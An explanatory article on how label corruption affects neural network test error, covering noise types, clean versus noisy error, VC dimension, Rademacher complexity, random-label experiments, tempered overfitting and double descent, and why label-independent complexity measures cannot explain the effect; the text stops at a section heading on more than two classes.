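# Label corruption and generalisation: why complexity measures that ignore the labels cannot explain the effect of noisy labels on test error

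## What do label corruption, test error and complexity measure mean?

Label corruption, or label noise, is the replacement of some labels in a training set with wrong or random ones, without changing the inputs. It happens by accident when annotators make mistakes or a web scraper attaches the wrong name to a photograph. Researchers also do it on purpose, because they can control the amount of corruption and keep everything else the same. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) found that standard image-recognition networks could fit their training images almost perfectly when every label was random. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, while the same network trained on the right labels does well. A theory of why networks work on new data has to explain that difference, but much of the classical theory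 relies on quantities that have the same value in both cases.

### Training error, test error and the gap between them

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the standard set-up using CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes (frogs, ships, trucks and so on). Each example pairs an input x, here the pixel values, with a label y. A classifier h is a function that assigns a label to every possible input. A learning algorithm takes a training set of n labelled examples and returns one classifier from its model class, the set of all classifiers it could return. For a neural network, the model class is the set of all functions that some setting of the connection weights produces.

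Two kinds of algorithm come up often in this subject, gradient descent and kernel classifiers. Gradient descent starts with some values for a network's weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network fits the training labels. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from one or a few examples at a time. A kernel classifier labels a new input by a weighted vote of the training examples, where examples more similar to the new input count for more. The kernel is the function that measures similarity.

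The theory assumes that training examples and new examples are all drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Training error is the share of training examples that the predictor h gets wrong. Test error is the probability that h gets a new example from the distribution wrong. Nobody can compute test error exactly, so people estimate it on examples kept out of training. The lowest test error that any predictor could reach is the Bayes error, which is above zero whenever the input does not fully determine the label.

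The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Papers use the term "generalization error" inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues use it for the gap, whereas *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) uses it for test error itself. The two are equal when training error is zero, which may be why the inconsistency causes so few problems.

When is a low training error good evidence of a low test error? If someone fixes a classifier before drawing the data, the answer is easy. Each training example is then a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability equal to the test error, and the training error is the average of n such tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, puts the chance of a discrepancy larger than ε at no more than 2exp(−2nε²). Learning breaks this argument, because the algorithm picks its classifier after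 looking at the data and may well pick one that got lucky. The usual repair, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out in full, is to ask for a guarantee that covers every classifier in the class at once. For a finite class of |H| classifiers, one adds up the |H| chances of failure, sets the total equal to a tolerated failure probability δ, and solves for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class then satisfies

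$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.023 for a class of a thousand classifiers, so test error exceeds training error by at most 2.3 percentage points. If there are two labels and the class contains a separate classifier for each of the 2^10,000 ways of labelling those examples, the square root rises to 0.59. A coin toss would be wrong only half the time, so the bound is useless, and such bounds are usually called vacuous.

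In most generalisation bounds, test error is at most training error plus a complexity term, with high probability over the draw of the training set. A complexity measure is the quantity that goes into the complexity term. Here it is the logarithm of the number of classifiers.

### Kinds of label corruption

The simplest kind is uniform, or symmetric, corruption. In the procedure of Zhang and colleagues, each label independently has a probability p of being thrown away, and a uniform random draw from the K classes takes its place. Some of these draws land on the original label by luck, one in K on average. The share of labels that end up wrong is therefore smaller than p, and Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, give the conversion, which in the present notation is

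$$\eta = p\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Here p is the corruption level and η the flip rate.

| Corruption level p | Flip rate η, 2 classes | Flip rate η, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The difference between p and η matters when comparing papers. In a two-class problem, "40 per cent noise" means that a fifth of the labels are wrong if the figure is p, and two fifths if it is η. At p = 1 the labels carry no information about the inputs, although a tenth of them are still correct in a ten-class problem.

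Real labelling mistakes are rarely this uniform. In class-dependent corruption, the chance of each wrong label depends on the true class, and a K × K table of probabilities describes the corruption fully. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the example of wolves that annotators mislabel as dogs. They also describe a circular version, common in experiments, in which a fixed share of the examples in each class get the label of the next class.

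In input-dependent corruption, the chance of a wrong label also depends on the individual example. A washed-out photograph of a dog that shows only its silhouette is easy to mistake for a black cat, while a sharp photograph of the same dog would keep its label. Similarly, a handwritten 4 whose open top has filled with specks looks like a 9. Both examples come from *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026), which produces such labels by degrading the inputs and having a pool of classifiers vote on the degraded copies. Uniform corruption is the least realistic of these processes but by far the most studied, because its effects can be worked out exactly.

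### Clean and noisy test error

When labels are unreliable, "test error" has two meanings. Clean test error is the error on new examples with correct labels, while noisy test error is the error on new examples whose labels were corrupted in the same way as the training labels. Toner and Storkey illustrate the difference with eight pictures that a scraper collected as chihuahuas, four of which show muffins. A classifier that recognises every chihuahua and rejects every muffin makes no mistakes but agrees with only half the labels.

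For two classes and symmetric flips, a short calculation links them. Write R for the clean test error. The classifier disagrees with a noisy label in two situations. Either it is wrong about the true label and the label did not flip, which has probability R(1 − η), or it is right about the true label and the label did flip, which has probability (1 − R)η. The sum is

$$\text{noisy error} = \eta + (1 - 2\eta)\times\text{clean error}$$

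Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs has a clean error of 10 per cent and the flip rate is 0.2. Of 1,000 new images, it gets 900 right and 100 wrong. Flipping a fifth of the labels makes 180 of the right answers look wrong and 20 of the wrong answers look right. The other 80 wrong answers still count as errors, so the classifier disagrees with 180 + 80 = 260 of the labels, or 26 per cent, which matches the formula. On the same labels, a perfect classifier would have an error of 20 per cent, and a coin toss would have an error of 50 per cent.

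With K classes the same reasoning is easier in terms of p. The label is a fresh random draw with probability p and clean otherwise. Any classifier misses a random label with probability 1 − 1/K, so noisy error is η + (1 − p) × clean error. Toner and Storkey trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 36 per cent of the labels flipped, and plotted noisy against clean accuracy after each pass through the data. The points fell almost exactly on the predicted line. The identity holds for error rates but not, in general, for the smoother losses that networks minimise in training.

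The simple formula also fails for other kinds of corruption. If the flip rate varies from input to input, Toner and Storkey show that the formula needs an extra term proportional to the covariance between the local flip rate and the classifier's local accuracy. When labels are flipped mostly on inputs that the classifier also tends to get wrong, noisy error is lower than the simple formula predicts. Uniform symmetric corruption (short of fully random labels) is the only kind for which the classifier with the lowest noisy error is guaranteed to have the lowest clean error as well. With 42 per cent class-dependent noise, choosing the depth of a decision tree by its noisy accuracy led to a clean accuracy 18 per cent below the best available. For a neural network on the same data, the two accuracies peaked at nearly the same point in training, so choosing by noisy accuracy does not always fail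 under this kind of noise.

A generalisation bound assumes that training examples and new examples come from the same distribution, so if the training labels are noisy, it limits the noisy test error. In the two-class case, one can invert the identity to get the clean error, which is (noisy error − η)/(1 − 2η). At η = 0.2, a guarantee of at most 30 per cent noisy error then becomes a guarantee of at most (0.30 − 0.20)/0.6, or about 17 per cent, clean error. The clean-error guarantee gets looser as η approaches one half, because the conversion multiplies any slack in the original bound by 1/(1 − 2η), which is a factor of ten at η = 0.45.

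A network that interpolates fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Its training error is zero, so its gap equals its noisy test error, which is at least η under symmetric flips with η below one half. At a flip rate of 0.2, the gap is at least 20 percentage points, however well the network tells cats from dogs.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting classifiers is no use for a neural network, whose weights can take infinitely many values. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces the count of classifiers with a count of the labellings they can produce. A two-class model class shatters a set of m inputs if, for each of the 2^m ways of labelling them, it contains a classifier that produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter:

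$$\mathrm{VC}(H) = \max\{m : \text{some } x_1,\dots,x_m \text{ receive all } 2^m \text{ labellings from } H\}$$

A straight line in the plane can classify points by giving a different label to each side. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labellings. In two of them, all the points share a label, so any line that misses the triangle works. In the other six, one point differs from the other two, and a line can always separate it from them. Lines therefore shatter the triangle. They cannot shatter any set of four points. For example, no line can separate the corners of a square when each pair of opposite corners shares a label and the two pairs have different labels. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore three. Lines fail on three points in a row when the middle one differs, but this does not lower the VC dimension, because only one set of three points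 has to be shattered.

In Valle-Pérez and Louis's form, the corresponding bound has a complexity term of C√((VC(H) + ln(1/δ))/n), where C is a fixed constant. The bound is useful only if the training set is much larger than the VC dimension, but current networks typically have a VC dimension far larger than the number of training examples.

VC dimension concerns the worst possible set of inputs. Rademacher complexity asks how flexible the class is on the inputs actually at hand. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, and let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent fair coin tosses with the same two values. The empirical Rademacher complexity is

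$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, h(x_i)\right]$$

To compute this complexity measure, we give every training input a random label, find the classifier in the class that agrees with those labels best, and record the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. We then average the result over many rounds of random labels. Lines can match any labelling of the three corners of the triangle, so their value is 1, the maximum. A class with a single classifier has the value 0, since random labels agree with it half the time on average. On the same three points, a class with two classifiers, one that always answers +1 and one that always answers −1, has the value 1/2. This is because all three labels are the same in a quarter of the rounds, and the better classifier scores 1, while in the other rounds it gets two right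 and one wrong and scores 1/3.

*Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (2019) offers a heuristic for why the ability to fit random labels limits the gap between training and test error on real data. In the worst case, the labels are unrelated to the inputs. Test error is then one half for any classifier, so the gap is one half minus the training error on random labels, which equals half the Rademacher complexity. The rigorous bound has larger constants. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) writes its complexity term as twice the Rademacher complexity plus 4√(2 ln(2/δ)/n), though constants vary with whether one computes the complexity from a classifier's predictions or from its errors. This worst-case reasoning is pessimistic, since real labels are usually related to the inputs.

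### Label-independent and label-dependent measures

A complexity measure is label-independent if its value stays the same when the labels change and everything else (model class, algorithm, inputs) stays fixed. VC dimension is label-independent because it depends only on the model class. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) likewise notes that VC-type bounds are identical for true and corrupted labels. Rademacher complexity is also label-independent, since the formula above contains the inputs and the coin tosses but no yᵢ. With two classes, the version computed from errors doesn't depend on the labels either.

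Uniform stability is a less obvious member of this group. It is the most that replacing one training example can change the loss on any example, across all possible training sets. It therefore doesn't depend on any particular labelling, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a property of the algorithm alone.

This division differs from the more familiar one between data-independent and data-dependent bounds, which Valle-Pérez and Louis use. Rademacher complexity is data-dependent in their sense because it varies with the inputs. That dependence doesn't help explain the effect of label corruption, which leaves the inputs unchanged.

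A measure is label-dependent if changing the labels while keeping the inputs fixed can change its value. The size of a trained network's weights is label-dependent because training on different labels leads to different weights. The margin is also label-dependent, since it is the network's score for an input's given label minus its highest score for any other label.

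## What happens to test error when training labels are corrupted?

Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers from 2016 on changed labels and kept everything else the same, including the learning rate. Most of their runs used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks that apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and two plain fully connected networks. Each network had between 1.2 and 1.75 million weights, or at least 24 per training image. These runs used no explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, to limit overfitting.

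| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Inception's training accuracy exceeds its test accuracy by about 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on this task.

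The result also holds at a larger scale. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A full-size, unregularised Inception network trained on random labels fitted 95.20 per cent of them without retuning, but its test accuracy was 0.11 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. The same network trained on the true labels reached a test accuracy of 59.80 per cent.

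Zhang and colleagues also corrupted the images. They rearranged the pixels in the same way for every image, rearranged them differently for each image, or replaced the images with random noise of the same mean and variance. The networks fitted the training data in all three cases. They began to fit pure noise sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because two photographs of trucks resemble each other, which makes them hard to label differently, while two images of noise have nothing in common.

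As the corruption level p rose from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10, training error stayed at zero while test error climbed steadily towards 90 per cent. A network trained on partly corrupted labels therefore still learns part of the rule relating images to their correct labels, even though it also fits every wrong label. Training took longer as p rose, but only by a small constant factor.

Regularisation changes this only slightly. With a standard penalty on large weights, Inception fitted every random label on CIFAR-10, and only AlexNet failed to converge. With randomly flipped and rotated copies of the images, Inception fitted 99.28 per cent of the random labels, after longer training and a change of settings. On the true labels, switching off all the regularisers lowered Inception's test accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet. The 18-point loss is large in practice, but small compared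 with the drop from 59.80 to 0.11 per cent when the labels are random.

### A network that can fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network can fit arbitrary labels with few weights. For any n distinct inputs with d coordinates each, and any n target values, some network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and 2n + d weights outputs exactly those values. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

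The construction first reduces each input to a single number. Choose a direction a such that the n inputs have different projections onto it, and sort them so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. Then place one threshold below each projection, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. The network is

$$c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max\{\langle a, z\rangle - b_j,\, 0\}$$

Only the first hidden unit is active on the first input, so w₁ alone determines the output there. The first two units are active on the second input, and w₂ can correct for the contribution of w₁. Each further weight sets one more output without changing the earlier ones. The equations form a triangular system with positive entries on the diagonal, which always has a solution. The direction a has d weights, and there are n thresholds and n output weights.

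Suppose three inputs have projections 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are +1, −1 and +1. The first equation is 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = −1, so w₂ = −8. The third gives w₃ = 16. Changing the labels changes the weights, but the equations always have a solution.

For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, the network in the theorem needs 102,352 weights if its output is a class number. The small Inception network has about sixteen times as many. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments showed that SGD finds weights that fit random labels. The theorem also doesn't cover performance on new inputs, where a network that uses only a single projection of each image would probably do badly.

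### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

How much does a given share of wrong labels cost? Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by what happens as the training set grows while the flip rate η stays fixed. Let Rₙ be the expected test error after training on n examples, R* the Bayes error and K the number of equally common classes. Then a method is

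- benign if Rₙ tends to R*,
- tempered if Rₙ tends to a value above R* but below 1 − 1/K,
- catastrophic if Rₙ tends to 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing.

Regression has the same three categories, except that a catastrophic method's squared error grows without limit.

The nearest-neighbour classifier is the easiest case to work out. It gives a new input the label of the closest training example, so it interpolates, since every training input is its own closest example. Take two classes with symmetric flips, and suppose that the true label depends only on the input and that the data are dense enough for neighbours to share a true label almost always. The classifier is then wrong about the true label when its neighbour's label has flipped, which happens with probability η. It disagrees with a noisy test label when exactly one of the two labels has flipped:

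$$\text{clean error} \approx \eta, \qquad \text{noisy error} \approx 2\eta(1-\eta)$$

When 20 per cent of labels are flipped (η = 0.2), the nearest-neighbour classifier has a test error of 20 per cent on clean labels and 32 per cent on corrupted ones. A perfect classifier would have errors of 0 and 20 per cent. More data does not help, because a closer neighbour is just as likely to have a flipped label. The method is therefore tempered, meaning that its error stays above the optimum but below chance. The 32 per cent figure agrees with a classical theorem that Belkin (2021) recalls in *Fit without fear*, which says that with enough data the nearest-neighbour error is at most twice the Bayes error.

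A majority vote among the three nearest neighbours is wrong only if at least two of their labels have flipped. At η = 0.2 this has probability 3 × 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.008, or about 10 per cent. If the number of neighbours grows slowly with n, the clean error goes to zero and the method is benign, but it no longer fits every training label.

Neural networks that interpolate also seem tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained a wide residual network (a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers) to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, at several flip rates and training-set sizes. Clean test error rose with the flip rate and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. They saw the same pattern both with ten classes and even when every input had the same correct label.

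In classification experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, the curves of clean error against flip rate approach straight lines with slope one, so each additional percentage point of wrong labels adds about one percentage point of clean error, as with the nearest neighbour. They call this pattern unexplained. It may not carry over to very large models, because they used data sets of moderate size at most.

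Stopping training early can reduce the error that corrupted labels cause. On a two-digit version of SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, networks stopped at the best moment approached zero clean error as the training set grew, even at sizeable flip rates. Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so stopping at the right time leaves many of the wrong labels unfitted.

### Kernel classifiers under heavy noise

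Some interpolating methods do much better than the nearest-neighbour method. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) trained kernel classifiers to fit corrupted labels exactly and tested them on labels with the same corruption. They used two common kernels, the Gaussian and the Laplacian, in which similarity falls with distance. The Laplacian has a sharp peak at distance zero, while the Gaussian is smooth.

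In one experiment, Belkin and colleagues drew two overlapping classes in 50 dimensions, so that even the best classifier had an error of 15.9 per cent. The interpolating classifier stayed within 5 per cent of the best possible accuracy, even with added label noise. On this problem and on MNIST, they raised the corruption level to p = 0.8. Test error stayed close to the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve, throughout. Belkin notes that the Laplacian kernel followed it very closely even at 0.8.

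These are noisy test errors, which makes the agreement look better than it is. With ten classes and p = 0.8, a perfect classifier has a noisy error of 72 per cent, and random guessing has 90 per cent. Each point of clean error adds only a fifth of a point of noisy error, by the identity in the previous section. A classifier with a noisy error of 74 per cent would therefore look nearly optimal on such a plot while getting 10 per cent of the digits wrong. Even so, the classifiers were well below chance error, and a nearest-neighbour rule would do far worse. In a two-class problem at p = 0.8, its noisy error would be 48 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the best classifier and 50 per cent for random guessing.

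In high dimensions, a classifier can fit a wrong label and still be right almost everywhere else, as Belkin shows with a geometric example. The training examples are the d + 1 corners of a simplex, the d-dimensional equivalent of a triangle. The correct label is +1 everywhere, but one corner is wrongly labelled −1. The classifier interpolates linearly between the corners and takes the sign of the result. Its predictions are wrong only in a half-size copy of the simplex at the mislabelled corner, which takes up 1/2^d of the volume. That fraction is a quarter in two dimensions and less than a thousandth in ten.

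Mallinar and colleagues found a related effect of dimension for kernel regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. A kernel's eigenvalues measure how readily it fits patterns, from coarse to fine. Suppose the i-th eigenvalue shrinks like i^(−α) with α above 1, the training targets contain noise of variance σ², and the method fits them exactly. As the training set grows, the squared error on equally noisy test targets tends to ασ², compared with a best possible value of σ². For the Laplacian kernel in d dimensions, α is 1 + 1/d, so the excess error is σ²/d. This overfitting is called tempered because the excess stays finite but above zero, and it becomes milder as the dimension rises. With a fixed penalty on the size of the solution, overfitting is benign, meaning that the excess tends to zero. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, but simulations matched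 its predictions.

For the Gaussian kernel, the same theory predicts catastrophic overfitting, which seems to contradict the experiments of Belkin and colleagues. The size of the data sets probably explains the discrepancy. The theory describes what happens as the number of examples grows without limit in a fixed dimension, and Mallinar and colleagues found that in higher dimensions it takes more examples before the Gaussian kernel's error starts to grow. Real data sets with many dimensions may never have enough examples for this to happen.

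Belkin and colleagues also counted how many passes through the data each kernel needed to fit every label. On MNIST, the Laplacian kernel needed 4 passes for the true labels and 7 for random ones, while the Gaussian kernel needed 20 and 873. Yet the two kernels had very similar test errors, with and without added noise. How easily a method fits random labels is therefore a poor guide to its test error.

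### Network size and the double-descent peak

How much wrong labels raise test error also depends on the size of the network. As the network grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the network can fit every training label.

Label noise raises the peak in test error. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), a residual network was trained on CIFAR-10 with 0, 10 and 20 per cent label noise. The peak rose with each increase in noise and moved towards larger networks, since noisy labels are harder to fit. Without noise there is sometimes no peak, as *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports for fully connected networks on MNIST. The review of earlier experiments in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information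 Content of Neural Representations* (2025) also reports that the peak rises with the share of noisy labels.

Small models lack the capacity to fit the wrong labels. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), small convolutional networks fitted mostly the correctly labelled images and had almost zero accuracy on the mislabelled ones. Networks near the interpolation threshold fitted both. Networks of that size have few ways to fit all the labels, so the function they learn has to bend sharply to pass through the wrong ones.

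Belkin's explanation for the second fall is that a larger model class contains all the interpolating functions of a smaller one, so its smoothest interpolating function is at least as smooth. If training favours smooth functions, each wrong label should distort nearby predictions less in a bigger network. A mathematical analysis in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) attributes the peak to a term that is proportional to the label noise and grows without bound at the threshold. Suitable regularisation keeps that term finite, which would explain why the peak then shrinks or disappears.

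### Networks drawn at random

All of these results involve a particular training method, which may explain them. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) avoid this problem by considering a large ReLU network whose weights are drawn uniformly at random from all the settings, within fixed limits, that fit the training data to a small tolerance. Nobody could run this procedure in practice, but any bias it has towards simple functions comes from the network's structure.

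The setting is regression, and an adversary may shift up to m of the n training values by a bounded amount. Error here means the probability that the network misses the correct value on a new input by more than the tolerance. Suppose a small network of width w and depth ℓ computes the correct rule closely enough, and the large network has width W and depth D. Under some further conditions on the inputs and the network's size, the error is, with high probability, at most of order

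$$\frac{W(wD + m)\,\ell}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. If m grows more slowly than n, and the networks stay the same size as far as the conditions allow, the bound shrinks towards zero despite the wrong labels.

The proof compares volumes in the space of weights. Madhow and Wang add a narrow spike to the small network at each corrupted example, so that it fits the wrong values but is almost unchanged elsewhere. An enormous number of weight settings make the large network reproduce this modified one, because most of the extra weights can take any value once certain units are switched off. Weight settings that fit the data but predict badly take up much less volume. A network drawn at random from those that fit the data therefore probably predicts well, although it need not contain actual spikes.

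If the corrupted share is a constant ε, the guarantee has a floor of roughly Wε, as in tempered overfitting. This guarantee is weak. With a width of 100 and 1 per cent of the labels corrupted, Wε is already 1 before constants and logarithms, and an error probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The result also holds for a suitable range of training-set sizes, and the guarantee eventually gets worse as n grows. It shows that fitting some wrong labels need not ruin a network, even without help from the optimiser, but it does not predict the error of any realistic network.

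### Human mistakes and random flips

CIFAR-10N, a relabelled version of the CIFAR-10 training set, allows a controlled comparison of human and artificial labelling mistakes. Hundreds of paid workers supplied three labels for each image, and picking one of the three at random gives about 17 to 18 per cent wrong labels. Researchers can then generate artificial labels in which each pair of classes is confused as often as in the human labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which introduced the dataset, reports that networks were less accurate, by as much as 6 per cent, when trained with human mistakes than with artificial ones at the same noise level.

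Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, studied how networks memorise artificial and human label noise. They trained 1,500 networks, each time leaving out a random 30 per cent of a chosen set of examples. For each example in the set, they compared how often networks predicted the given label when trained with and without that example. A large difference means that the networks memorised the label. Networks often failed to learn the wrong label when the noise was artificial, but with human noise they more often predicted the wrong label even when the example was missing from the training set.

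The networks could infer the wrong labels without memorising them because similar images had the same mistake. Wrongly labelled deer, for example, formed a tight group whose most common label was "horse". A vote among neighbours corrects an isolated wrong label, but not one that the neighbours share, because the wrong label is then part of the pattern in the data.

Lim and colleagues tested this idea by flipping labels in clusters of similar images. They compared the results with an existing scheme that flips labels near a trained network's decision boundary, where the network is least certain. Every training method they tried was less accurate with the clustered flips. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 4.5 to 9 points lower than under the boundary scheme at 35 per cent noise, and 14 to 30 points lower at their higher noise level.

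A different measurement also suggests that human labelling mistakes are less isolated than random flips. *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) estimates how much each example contributes to a network's weights. Mislabelled examples contribute more than correctly labelled ones, but the increase is smaller for human mistakes than for random flips. A brown dog on grass is less unusual with the label "deer" than with the label "airplane".

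The newest comparison, by Islam and colleagues, gives more mixed results. It compares data sets whose labels were obtained from degraded images with an older benchmark whose wrong labels come from imperfect classifiers applied to clean images. With ordinary training, the source of the noise made little difference at low and medium rates. With about 11 per cent wrong labels, clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.4 per cent on the older benchmark and between 84.0 and 85.0 per cent on the new data sets. With about 19 per cent wrong labels, it was 79.1 per cent on the older benchmark and between 78.2 and 80.4 per cent on the new data sets. At higher rates, two popular training methods designed for noisy labels failed on some of the new data sets in ways they did not on the older benchmark at similar rates.

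Severe image degradation tends to give many different images the same label. On CIFAR-10, heavy pixel noise produces too many "frog" labels, and blur produces too many "cat" labels. Mild fog, frost or loss of contrast produces labels much closer to those of human annotators. The flip rate alone is therefore not enough to predict test error, and real labelling mistakes may raise test error more than results for uniform noise suggest, especially when they affect whole groups of similar images.

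### When wrong labels help

Corrupting labels can also improve a classifier. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, show that it acts like a penalty on confident predictions. In a two-class problem, a redrawn label is a coin toss, so for any fixed classifier the average training loss over the random corruption is

$$(1-p)\left[\text{clean loss} + \frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{average loss on coin-toss labels}\right]$$

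The second term is large for a classifier with extreme scores, because half of the coin-toss labels contradict its predictions. A common choice of loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score in favour of the given label. Averaged over the coin tosses, this loss is 0.69 for a score of 0 and 2.5 for a score of 5 in either direction. For linear classifiers, the penalty is equivalent, up to constants, to a penalty on the length of the weight vector.

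Such a penalty matters most if a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly. Multiplying its weights by a larger number then always lowers the logistic loss, so there is no best set of weights. A few wrong labels stop this growth. Lee and Barber prove that, with n examples and d input features, the excess test loss is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\eta} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\eta}}\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}$$

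provided that the flip rate η is not too small. The first term is the harm done by the wrong labels and the second is the benefit of having a penalty. The sum is smallest when η is of order √(d log n / n), which for ten features and a million examples is about 1 per cent, ignoring constants. Since this is only an upper bound, the best flip rate for a particular problem could well be zero. The result is also about loss. Rescaling a linear classifier's weights does not change any of its predicted labels, so a lower loss need not mean fewer mistakes.

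*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomly flipping labels during training can reduce test error. The original labels are correct, and the training algorithm flips a new, small random share of them at every step. Each input in the paper's model has two parts, a weak signal that determines the label and strong random noise that is different for every example. A two-layer network trained by ordinary gradient descent can fit the training labels by memorising this noise, and its test error stays at or above 24 per cent. With random flips, the network's memorisation of the noise stops growing because the labels keep changing, but it continues to learn the signal, which all the examples share. Test error then becomes very small if the inputs have enough dimensions relative to the number of examples.

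This differs from ordinary label corruption, where the wrong labels stay in place and the network has time to fit them. With fresh flips, the training loss never gets close to zero. Huang and colleagues also tried the method with a standard convolutional network on a subset of CIFAR-10, and added noise to the fine detail of the images. The flips improved test accuracy, and the improvement grew as the images became noisier.

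## Why can a measure that ignores the labels not explain this?

A label-independent measure has the same value for true and random labels, so it cannot explain why Inception's test error on CIFAR-10 rises from about 14 to 90 per cent when random labels replace the true ones. If a network can fit random labels, every valid bound with a label-independent complexity term is also close to useless for that network, even when all the labels are correct.

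### Where the labels cancel

Generalisation bounds based on Rademacher complexity are about errors, and the labels decide which predictions are errors. The proof of such a bound starts with an imaginary second sample, drawn from the same distribution as the training set, whose error rate stands in for the test error. Each training example is paired with one from the second sample, and a coin toss decides whether to swap them. Because both samples come from the same distribution, the swaps make no difference on average, but they put a random sign σᵢ in front of each error. This leads to the Rademacher complexity of the loss class, which contains, for each classifier h, the function that equals 1 where h is wrong and 0 where it is right.

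With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the product y h(x) is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The error is therefore

$$\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y] = \frac{1 - y\,h(x)}{2}$$

The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* substitutes this into the definition:

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\frac{1-y_i h(x_i)}{2}\right] = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (-\sigma_i y_i)\,h(x_i)\right] = \frac{1}{2}\,\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(H)$$

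The terms σᵢ/2 drop out because they are the same for every classifier and average to zero. Each σᵢ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and multiplying it by −yᵢ, which is fixed at +1 or −1, doesn't change that. The products −σᵢyᵢ therefore have the same distribution as the σᵢ, so we can replace them with the σᵢ, which removes the labels from the expression.

The class from the first section has two classifiers, one that always answers +1 and one that always answers −1. On three inputs all labelled +1, the first makes no errors and the second makes three. The better match between their error patterns and the random signs then averages 1/4. If the labels are instead +1, −1 and +1, the first makes one error and the second makes two. The error patterns change, but the average is still 1/4, half the class's Rademacher complexity of 1/2.

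Some definitions, such as Zhao's, take the absolute value of the sum. The terms σᵢ/2 then no longer drop out, and the labels have a small effect of at most 1/(2√n) in either direction. For 50,000 images, the values for two labellings therefore differ by less than half a percentage point.

The proof produces one copy of the loss-class complexity for each of the two samples, and the resulting factor of two cancels the half. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H satisfies

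$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(H) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If the complexity measure ignores the labels, they affect the bound only through the training error. Ngo (2011) points out in *Rademacher complexity and the uniform convergence theorem* that a class that shatters the training inputs has a Rademacher complexity of 1. The bound on test error is then above 100 per cent for both true and random labels.

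### More than two classes

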